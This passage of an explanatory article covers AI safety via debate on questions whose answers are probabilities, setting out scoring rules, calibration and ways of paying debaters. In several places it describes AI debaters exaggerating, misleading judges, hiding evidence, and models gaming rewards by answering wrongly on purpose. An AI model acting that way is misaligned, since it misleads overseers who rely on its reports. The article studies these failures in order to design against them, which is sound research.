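# Judging debates when the facts are known only as probabilities

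## What does a debate protocol assume about truth?

In AI safety research, debate is a way to supervise AI systems that know more than whoever is checking their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge's verdict is the reward that trains the debaters. Most work on debate assumes that one answer is true and the other false. Many questions worth asking a capable AI system don't fit that assumption. All the available evidence may support only a probability that a new drug will pass its next trial, or that a policy caused a fall in crime.

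### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) start from a problem with human feedback. People can train an AI system by rating what it does, but their ratings stop being useful once the work is too hard for them to assess. A second system could point out flaws in the work. Those criticisms might also be wrong, so the first system should be able to reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute reaches something the person can judge.

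Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The paper's sample instruction to the judge is to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". Debate is needed only in training. Afterwards the system can just give its opening answer, which training should have made honest.

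In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or temperatures. If both debaters are strong, the judge can take the result as evidence about all the lines of argument they left out.

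The protocol depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

They also gave a mathematical analogy in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. H reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. In a two-move debate about a question q, Alice makes a statement x and Bob answers with y. Alice can force a win exactly when there is some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever y Bob picks. More moves let the same limited judge settle harder questions, up to everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

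Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below some huge number. She must give counts for each half of the range that add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can check for primality. The method works because a false total always contains a false part and the judge can check the final claim directly.

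Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy indicates how much the opposing debater helps.

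### Where true-or-false comes in

The 2018 rules leave some room for hedged answers. Debaters choose what to argue for, and Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. For arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated that confidence. They also raised the idea of replacing the win-or-lose result with a score anywhere between −1 and 1. But they tested none of this, and the judge in their theorem returns only one bit.

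Later work mostly kept the one bit and added two restrictions.

Experimenters assign the debaters' sides. In the 2018 paper's experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, one program had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The reasoning was that if the honest program beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to win would become honest. Michael and colleagues likewise assigned human debaters at random to a correct and an incorrect answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added an "open debate" in which one debater defends whichever of the two answers it would itself have chosen.

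Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave one debater a true statement about a scientific or technological development and the other a false one. They worried that the models, which developers had tuned to be truthful, would drift toward a shared position, so they required each debater to argue consistently for its side. That precaution is sensible when one side is wrong. But if the evidence supported a 70% probability that a statement was true, the shared position would be the right answer, and the rule would prevent the debaters from reaching it.

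The other restriction is that the questions come with an answer key. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, and kept only those on which every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the keyed answer and rated it unambiguous. Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, and reduced multiple-choice questions to the correct option and one random wrong one. Researchers use such questions so that they can check whether the judge is right. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an experiment on code and logic puzzles, names research proposals and experimental plans as the real target, but notes that someone who started with those could not check the verdicts.

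OpenAI's debate team made the same choice in 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Two of their six criteria for a good question were that anyone who understood the problem would see one clearly right answer, and that debaters could answer from understanding and not only from observation.

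A question about slinkies failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation for what the spring does, although videos showed it clearly. The team neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater's only argument is that something has been observed. Several other questions failed because the team noticed, while building the dishonest case, that they were underspecified and that a different answer was fairly reasonable.

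These criteria are good for debugging a new mechanism, since the experimenters need to know when it has failed. But they also exclude a lot of ordinary probabilistic evidence. For example, the observation that drugs of this type have passed about seven trials in ten may be the best evidence available, even though there is often no deeper explanation for it.

The team's instructions to judges also relied on claims being either true or false. Judges were to assume that exactly one player was trying to be helpful and make true claims, so compelling evidence of a lie could decide the debate. Barnes and colleagues thought catching a lie could be much easier than weighing the strength of two cases. When the answer is a probability, there may be no lie to catch, so the judge has to weigh the cases.

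Current theory still assumes that questions have definite answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the literature on supervising stronger AI systems as generally assuming problems whose correct answers a verifier can certify. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have a debater break a claim into sub-claims, for instance that a majority of correct published papers support some statistical assumption. The debater may say that two thirds of the papers do, but each paper either counts or does not, and the assumption is either justified or unjustified. The proofs model human judgement as a function that answers every question with 0 or 1.

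### Four kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

Some outcomes depend on chance, so no amount of research can settle them in advance, as with the toss of a fair coin. Irving and colleagues found this problem in debates about simulations. Debaters can settle a dispute about a long deterministic simulation by repeatedly halving it until they disagree about a single step. If each step includes random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues did not settle on a natural protocol for such cases.

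The evidence may be too incomplete to settle a question that has a true answer. Suppose a ship sank either because a valve failed or because the crew left a hatch open, and the wreck lies too deep to inspect. One explanation is true, but the debaters do not know which. In the reading-comprehension experiments, by contrast, both debaters can read the full story and only the judge cannot.

Human judgement is noisy. Two doctors can read the same scan differently, and the same doctor can read it differently on another day. Likewise, two judges can reach different verdicts from the same debate transcript. If seven of ten judges vote "yes" after reading a debate about whether a drug works, that doesn't mean the drug has a 70% chance of working. If all ten judges put the chance at 70% and each voted for the more likely answer, all ten would vote "yes".

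Finally, the question may be vague. In the 2019 physics debates, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air trapped in it, and a dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings when convenient. Assigning a probability to the answer doesn't resolve this, so someone has to reword the question or make the debater commit to one meaning.

Chance and incomplete evidence can leave a question uncertain even when everyone agrees on its wording and the judges make no mistakes. The correct answer is then a probability, and a debate that ends with one has not necessarily gone badly.

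### A drug trial at 70%

Suppose a drug did well in a small study and is now entering a large trial with a clear, pre-announced test of success. The debaters are arguing about whether the trial will succeed, and all the evidence available to them, including the earlier study and the record of similar drugs, supports a 70% probability that it will.

A credence is the probability that a person or model assigns to a claim. A judge who has weighed this evidence correctly has a credence of 70% in success. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the claims come true, so about 70% of the claims they give a probability of 70% come true. Calibration can be seen only over many questions, so the result of this one trial cannot establish whether 70% was the right number.

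An honest debater, in the sense needed here, states the probability the evidence supports and makes no claim it believes is false. Experimenters have generally used the term differently. Michael and colleagues use it for the debater arguing for the answer marked correct, which causes few problems when both debaters can look the answer up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that a debater defending a false statement is lying only if it believes the statement is false. A debater convinced of a wrong answer might argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one, which would undercut the premise that lies are harder to defend.

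In the drug trial example, being honest is different from being right about the outcome, even when everyone reads the evidence correctly. Out of a hundred trials with evidence this strong, about seventy would succeed and thirty would fail. A debater who said "70%" each time would be honest in all hundred. A debater who insisted each time that the trial would fail would be right about thirty times, but would overstate the case against the drug every time. If the experimenters wait for the results and label whichever side turned out right "honest", the second debater gets that label about thirty times, and a reward based on it would reinforce the same bad reasoning.

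In the standard format, one debater is assigned "the trial will succeed" and the other "it will fail". The first describes the encouraging early study, and the second lists similar drugs that failed. All these facts can be true, but both conclusions claim more than the evidence supports. A judge who weighs the evidence correctly and arrives at a 70% chance of success has to answer "succeed", as would a judge at 51% or 99%. Allowing a draw does not help much. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan under which debates can go undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, but "undecided" would not distinguish 70% from 50%.

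A protocol comes closer to handling uncertain facts if it asks the judge for a probability. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges reported credences such as 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. They earned points under a proper scoring rule, which gives judges the best expected score when they report their true credence. But the story settled the question, so a judge at 70% still had something to learn, and a perfect debate would have ended near 100%, whereas a perfect debate about the drug would end at 70%. The debaters' scores rose with the probability the judge gave to their assigned answer, so under the same rule the debater arguing that the drug will succeed would gain by pushing the judge to 95%.

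Suppose the debaters may choose their answers freely, as in the 2018 rules, and Alice says "70%" while Bob says "it will certainly succeed". If the judge rules before the trial ends, the judge must decide whether "the probability is 70%" is true or false, with no known answer to check it against. If the judge waits and gives the win to whoever came closer to the outcome, Bob wins whenever the trial succeeds, which happens seven times in ten if Alice is right. He would win just as often by saying 71%.

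## Which scores make an honest probability the best report?

We can compare Alice's 70% with Bob's certainty by waiting for the trial result and scoring each of them on the number they gave. Debaters who want a high score will then report whatever number they expect to earn it, whether or not they believe it, so their honesty depends on how the score is calculated.

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters would end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. He wanted a scoring method that would never tempt forecasters to report anything other than what they believed, and he found one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

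### Proper and strictly proper

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Suppose someone's credence in an event is p, and they report r. Given that credence, their expected score is p times the score if the event happens, plus (1 − p) times the score if it doesn't. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. These definitions follow *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; usually cited in its 2007 journal version).

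A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can reward other reports as much as the honest one. Suppose a forecaster gets one point if the outcome they called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise. If their credence in the drug is 70%, they expect 0.7 points for reporting 70%, and no report does better, so the rule is proper. But they also expect 0.7 points for reporting 51% or 99%, so it isn't strictly proper. Grading judges only on whether they picked the right side likewise gives them no incentive to report their actual credence.

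### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone with credence p who reports r expects a loss of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the smallest expected loss and the score is strictly proper. Misreporting raises the expected loss by exactly the square of the gap between the credence and the report.

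For the drug trial, p = 0.7. A debater who reports 70% expects a loss of 0.21. Reporting 95% adds 0.25², or about 0.06, for a total of about 0.27, and reporting 100% brings the loss to 0.30. Even 50%, which expresses no opinion, does better than either exaggeration, at 0.25. As Brier put it, a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". (His original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

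### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so it is log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it doesn't. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. The expected score is

p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r).

With natural logarithms, the slope of the expected score as r changes is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). The slope is positive when r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest only at the honest report. Gneiting and Raftery trace this rule back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

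Logarithms to base 2 give scores in bits. A report of 50% scores −1 bit whatever happens. In the drug trial, a debater who reports 70% expects about −0.88 bits, and one who reports 95% expects about −1.35. A debater who reports 100% has a 30% chance of scoring minus infinity, so the expected score is also minus infinity.

Michael and colleagues used this rule for the human judges in their debates. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the credence they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. The deduction depends only on the number of rounds, so it doesn't change which credence is best to report. Before judges committed to a credence, the interface showed them the score they would get if each answer were correct. Ignoring the deduction, a judge who gave one answer 70% would score −0.51 bits if that answer was correct and −1.74 bits if the other was.

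### The linear score

A simpler idea is to pay a forecaster the probability they gave to the true answer. Someone who said 70% would get 0.7 if the drug succeeded and 0.3 if it failed. This looks fair, but it isn't proper. The expected payment is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r,

which is a straight line in r. If p is above one half, the line slopes upward and the best report is 100%. If p is below one half, the best report is 0%. Penalising the absolute difference between report and outcome comes to the same thing, since that difference is just 1 minus the linear score.

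Expected scores when the evidence-supported probability of success is 70%:

| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score in bits (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.27 | −1.35 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

People learn to exploit improper scoring rules. Nelson and Bessler (1989) had laboratory subjects make probability forecasts that were scored by an improper rule. Over many rounds the subjects behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced subjects sometimes missed the best strategy in the early rounds.

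AI training can also use a linear score without anyone intending it. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to several options, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a small decision-making model, points out that the expected reward is the probability the model gave to the right option, and that this reward is largest when all the probability is on one option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that such training will produce an overconfident model.

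Both papers describe the same repair, which is to subtract from the reward the probability the model gave to the option it picked. A correct answer given 70% then earns 0.3, and a wrong answer given 70% loses 0.7. On average, this reward pushes the model in exactly the direction that lowers its Brier score. In each of *SanSi*'s three training runs, the repaired reward gave slightly better calibration than ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy.

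### What proper scores have in common

The Brier and log scores belong to a large family called proper scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave the first general description of the family in 1956, for questions with finitely many outcomes. Leonard Savage used proper scores in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous version of his result.

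The result has a simple picture. Let G(p) be the score that an honest reporter with credence p expects, and draw it as a curve. Someone with credence p who reports r instead expects

G(r) + (p − r)G′(r),

which is the height, at p, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. If the curve bends upward everywhere, each of these lines lies below it except at the point of contact, so every dishonest report does worse than the honest one. Any curve that bends upward in this way produces a strictly proper score.

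The same shape gives a debater a reason to look for evidence. Suppose a second study of the drug would move their honest credence from 70% to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. Without reading the study, they expect a Brier loss of 0.21. If they read it, their expected loss will be either 0.09 or 0.25, which averages 0.17. Under a proper score, looking at more evidence never makes a debater's expected score worse.

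Proper scores differ in which errors they penalize most. Suppose many hospitals must decide now whether to prepare for the drug, and each will prepare only if the reported probability of success is above its own threshold. A hospital with threshold q loses q if it prepares and the drug fails, and 1 − q if it doesn't prepare and the drug succeeds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is half the Brier score. The log score instead weights each threshold by 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery credit this way of building scores to Mark Schervish's work in 1989.

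### Brier or log?

The log score therefore penalizes unjustified extreme claims more heavily than the Brier score does. If the evidence supports 99% and a debater says 99.9%, the expected Brier loss rises by 0.000081, the same as if the evidence supports 50% and the debater says 50.9%. Under the log score, the error near certainty raises the expected loss almost ninety times as much as the one near 50%. This makes the log score attractive when the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk matters, as it does for many safety questions.

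The log score's penalty has no upper limit, which is a drawback. A forecaster who gives 99.9% to a wrong answer loses about 10 bits, roughly what an honest forecaster expects to lose on eleven questions like the drug trial. In a set of a hundred questions, that one miss lowers the average score by 0.1 bits. The Brier loss on any question is at most 1. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a small model that outputs probabilities for decisions, cites this limit as an advantage of the Brier score, although the model's training combines both scores.

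Under the log score, someone who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Robert Winkler avoided this in a 1971 experiment by treating probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001, according to a post on Decision Science News. AI researchers use the same fix, known as clipping. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) clipped probabilities at both ends when they trained a language model with the log score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

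If a score is clipped so that every report above 99.9% counts as 99.9%, a debater who believes 99.95% gets the same score for reporting 99.95% as for reporting 100%. The clipped score is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper at the extremes.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of score matters in practice. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on about 7,000 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule, and then tested the copies on 965 new questions. In the main experiment, the copies trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score used to train them. The Brier scores were 0.1648 for the Brier-trained copy and 0.1653 for the log-trained copy, and their log scores, in natural-log units, were −0.519 and −0.513 respectively.

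These gaps are too small to mean much. Turtel and colleagues clipped probabilities at 0.001, which limits the worst log score to about −6.9. Getting that score on one question in all five sampled answers would lower a model's average by about 0.007, which is more than the gap in log score. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each rule, the log-trained models scored slightly better on both measures.

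One difference between the Brier-trained and log-trained models held up on repetition. The team estimated that the Brier-trained models picked up more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random variation in their forecasts. A rule that puts most of its weight on thresholds near 50% did clearly worse than either, with a Brier score of 0.173, though still better than the untrained model's 0.186. For debates about ordinary uncertain questions, there is little evidence for preferring log to Brier or the reverse, but the Brier score's fixed limit makes small experiments easier to interpret.

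### How a proper score can still fail

A proper score favors honest probabilities on average, so the advantage of honesty may take many questions to show. In a single trial, Bob still outscores Alice by exaggerating whenever the drug succeeds. Over ten similar trials with independent results, a debater who always says 95% beats one who always says 70% about 15% of the time, under either the Brier or the log score.

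The theory also assumes that reporters care only about their average score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, notes that people are often not neutral about risk. Someone who dislikes risk might believe 70% but report a number closer to 50%, because reporting 50% guarantees a Brier loss of 0.25. A debater who only wants to beat an opponent also has different incentives from one who wants the best score.

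Training algorithms can also distort the incentive. A common method samples several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Turtel and colleagues removed the division because it makes the strength of the training signal depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample, so the signal loses the scoring rule's original scale.

A more serious problem arises when the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues saw this happen in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). When they trained a small model using only the Brier score or only the log score, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

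*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier loss. A model that has probability p of being right and reports p has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and an honest confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this method and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%, respectively.

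The log score doesn't work as a direct substitute. If the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the natural-log score, a model that is less than about 65% sure scores better by deliberately answering wrongly. When Tan and colleagues tested this reward on questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 20% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 2% on the hardest. Reducing the weight on the log score to about 0.19 restored accuracy, and clipping very low and very high confidences would remove the remaining incentive to answer wrongly.

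In the drug trial the question is fixed, so debaters can't choose which claims to put numbers on. When they can choose, they could fill their speeches with safe, irrelevant claims. A proper score makes the honest probability the best report for a given claim, but it doesn't encourage debaters to choose relevant claims.

### Why calibration is not enough

It might seem simpler to skip these scores and check calibration directly. The trouble is that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and useless.

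Suppose there are 200 drug trials. In 100 of them the early evidence is strong, and 70 succeed. In the other 100 it is weak, and 30 succeed. The overall success rate, or base rate, is 50%. A forecaster who says "50%" every time is calibrated, because half of the trials succeed, but the judge can't learn from these forecasts which drugs are more promising.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two qualities. He split the average Brier score into three parts:

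Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Calculating reliability and resolution requires grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Despite the name, a large value is bad, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, so it is large when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events.

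Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains more simply where the parts come from. Reliability is how much the Brier score improves when each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed for that group. Resolution is how much better these corrected forecasts do than stating the base rate every time, and uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast. Other proper scores, including the log score, split in the same way.

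Here are three forecasters on the two hundred trials:

| Forecaster | Report with strong evidence | Report with weak evidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Honest | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The overconfident forecaster has the worst score of the three, yet separates the good drugs from the bad ones just as well as the honest forecaster. A judge who had seen this forecaster's record could read "95%" as 70% and have the same information the honest forecaster gives. Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can repair reliability but can't improve resolution. A judge couldn't learn which drugs had strong evidence by adjusting the base-rate forecaster's numbers.

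Brier had seen this in a series of 85 rain forecasts, where the stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. He warned that even a good match between forecasts and frequencies wouldn't show how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster can justify a probability near 0 or 1.

Machine-learning papers often report expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of forecasts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports this error but doesn't use it to choose between methods, because after calibration even always forecasting the base rate gives zero error. The paper relies on the Brier and log scores, which also depend on how informative the forecasts are.

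The uncertainty term shows why a Brier score means little without the base rate. In the test set used by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would score about 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, only slightly better, and training roughly doubled its lead over that constant forecast. On a question set where 90% of the answers were "yes", always saying "90%" would score 0.09, which looks far more impressive but requires no knowledge of any particular case.

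A common way to adjust for this is a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over the base-rate forecast by the improvement that perfect forecasts would achieve. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is still safer to reward debaters by the plain Brier score and use the skill score only to describe the results.

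## How should debaters be paid when the outcome will become known?

Proper scores favor honesty in someone who cares only about their own average score, but debaters compete with each other. Irving and colleagues designed debate to be zero-sum, and two simple payment methods keep it that way when a question will resolve, as the drug trial will. The debater whose probability was closer to the outcome could win outright, or the debater with the worse Brier score could pay the other the difference between their scores. The two methods affect honesty very differently.

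### Closest wins

In the drug trial, this rule rewards Bob for exaggerating. If Alice honestly says 70% and he says 80%, he wins whenever the trial succeeds, which is 70% of the time.

Alice can do the same to him by saying 81%, and he can reply with 82%. This stops only when both say 100%. At that point they tie, and a debater who went back to 99% would win only if the drug failed. The same would happen if the evidence supported 51%, so the judge would learn only which outcome is more likely from the two numbers. Switching from the Brier score to the log score wouldn't help, because on a single yes-or-no question both scores favor whichever report is closer to the outcome.

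*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. It shows that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%, and that a decision maker who knows this can revise the reported probabilities to correct for it. This works only if the reports still vary with the evidence, so it can't recover any information once both debaters say 100%.

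People do this in real contests. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle in which entrants predicted college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, rather than the most accurate one.

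Scoring many questions together doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose there are ten drug trials like this one, and the debater with the lower total Brier score wins. If Alice says 70% every time, Bob can say 70% nine times and 71% once. Their scores are equal on the nine matching trials, so Bob wins whenever the other trial succeeds, which is again 70% of the time. He has to predict Alice's numbers to do this, but that may be easy if they have both read the same evidence.

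### The difference of scores

Now suppose Bob receives Alice's Brier loss minus his own, and Alice receives the reverse. With reports of 70% and 80%, Bob gains 0.05 if the trial succeeds (0.09 − 0.04) and loses 0.15 if it fails (0.49 − 0.64). On average he loses 0.01, because his expected Brier loss is 0.22 and Alice's is 0.21. He still gains in seven trials out of ten, but his larger losses in the other three outweigh these gains.

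If Alice reports a, Bob reports b and the evidence-supported probability is p, Bob's expected payment is

(a − p)² − (b − p)².

Bob can't control the first term, so his best report is b = p whatever Alice says. The same holds for Alice. If both are honest, they both expect zero.

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, extended this idea to any number of forecasters by subtracting the average of everyone else's payments from each forecaster's own. Splitting a prize in proportion to the debaters' scores would instead reward misreporting. Suppose each score is 1 minus the Brier loss, and Alice and Bob both believe the probability is 70%. If Alice reports 70%, Bob does best by saying a little over 62%. His score counts for more when Alice's is low, so he gains by leaning toward the outcome she thinks less likely.

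Honesty is a debater's best strategy under the difference of scores only if two conditions hold. First, the debater must be trying to maximize its expected score. A debater that cares only about finishing ahead, by any margin, has the same incentives as in the closest-wins game.

The second condition, that a debater's report must not influence its opponent's, is harder to guarantee because each side in a debate hears the other's arguments. Suppose the debaters argue first and then write down their final numbers in private. If Alice's speeches persuade Bob to write 90% while she writes 70%, she expects to gain 0.04. The payment rewards her as much for misleading Bob as for being more accurate than he is.

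It also discourages sharing evidence. Suppose only Alice has read the second study from the earlier example, which moves an honest credence from 70% to either 90% or 50%. If she keeps it to herself and Bob stays at 70%, she expects to gain 0.04. If she describes it in the debate, the judge is better informed, but she and Bob both report the new number and she gains nothing.

### A lottery for a single prize

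Witkowski and colleagues proved that when there can be only one winner, no deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. The rule has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one.

They fix this by awarding the prize by lottery. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the organizer then shifts the chances toward the one with the better Brier score by half the difference between their scores. In the example, Bob's forecast of 80% gives him a 52.5% chance of the prize if the trial succeeds and 42.5% if it fails. Overall he wins 49.5% of the time, compared with 70% under closest wins. Under this rule, even a debater that cares only about winning does best by being honest, whatever its attitude to risk.

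However, the lottery is noisy. When there are many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty stays optimal if the forecasters believe the questions are unrelated, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But if Alice always says 70% and Bob always says 80%, it takes about 40,000 questions before Alice's expected lead in lotteries won is twice the standard error. Adding up the differences in Brier score directly takes about 340. Developers who train AI debaters can use any number as a reward, so they have little reason to add a lottery unless their training setup accepts only wins and losses.

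### Paying for each improvement

A different payment gives Alice a reason to reveal the second study. The economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, in which each participant earns the amount by which they improve the current forecast. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains the procedure.

A sponsor posts a starting probability, and anyone may then replace the current probability with a new one. When the question resolves, each person receives the score of the probability they posted, minus the score of the one they replaced. The probability they post doesn't affect the score that is subtracted, so someone who posts only once faces an ordinary proper scoring rule and does best by reporting the probability they believe.

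Suppose the sponsor starts the drug question at 50%. Alice describes the encouraging early study and moves the probability to 80%. Bob points to similar drugs that failed and moves it to 60%. Alice then explains why some of those failures don't apply, and moves it to 70%, the probability that all the evidence supports. Using the log score in bits, they receive:

| Move | If the trial succeeds | If the trial fails | Expected payment at 70% |
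| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, 50% to 80% | +0.678 | −1.322 | +0.08 |
| Bob, 80% to 60% | −0.415 | +1.000 | +0.01 |
| Alice, 60% to 70% | +0.222 | −0.415 | +0.03 |
| Total | +0.485 | −0.737 | +0.12 |

Bob had a good point but overstated it. His 60% is about as far from 70% as Alice's 80% was, so he expects to earn almost nothing.

The sponsor pays each intermediate score once and deducts it once, so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. The sponsor can therefore allow any number of rounds. If the first probability is 50%, the sponsor can lose at most one bit. The sponsor pays for the information, so the game isn't zero-sum and Alice can profit from revealing what she knows.

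In Hanson's version, the speakers set the probability themselves. In a debate, the judge's credence would replace that probability, and debaters would earn money by making it more accurate. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure. Experts speak in turn, each giving a probability and an explanation, and a supervisor states a new credence after each one. The supervisor earns a log score for accuracy, and each expert earns the improvement in that score after their turn.

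The explanations matter because experts often rely on the same evidence. Suppose the supervisor starts at 50% and two experts each say 70%. The supervisor should move to about 84% if the experts read different, independent studies, but only to 70% if they read the same study. The supervisor can't tell which case it is from the two estimates alone.

But explaining takes effort, and an expert who could change the supervisor's belief just as much by giving only a number would have no reason to explain. So the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring any number that comes without an explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with this commitment, there is an equilibrium in which the experts report their beliefs and reasons truthfully. They note that their procedure resembles Evan Hubinger's proposal for AI safety via market making, though theirs is not adversarial. Their proof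 assumes that the supervisor updates correctly on what the experts say. If the judge is easy to mislead, a debater could still profit by causing a mistake and later correcting it.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) makes a similar change to Hanson's rule by letting traders submit evidence alongside their probabilities.

### When speakers gain by waiting

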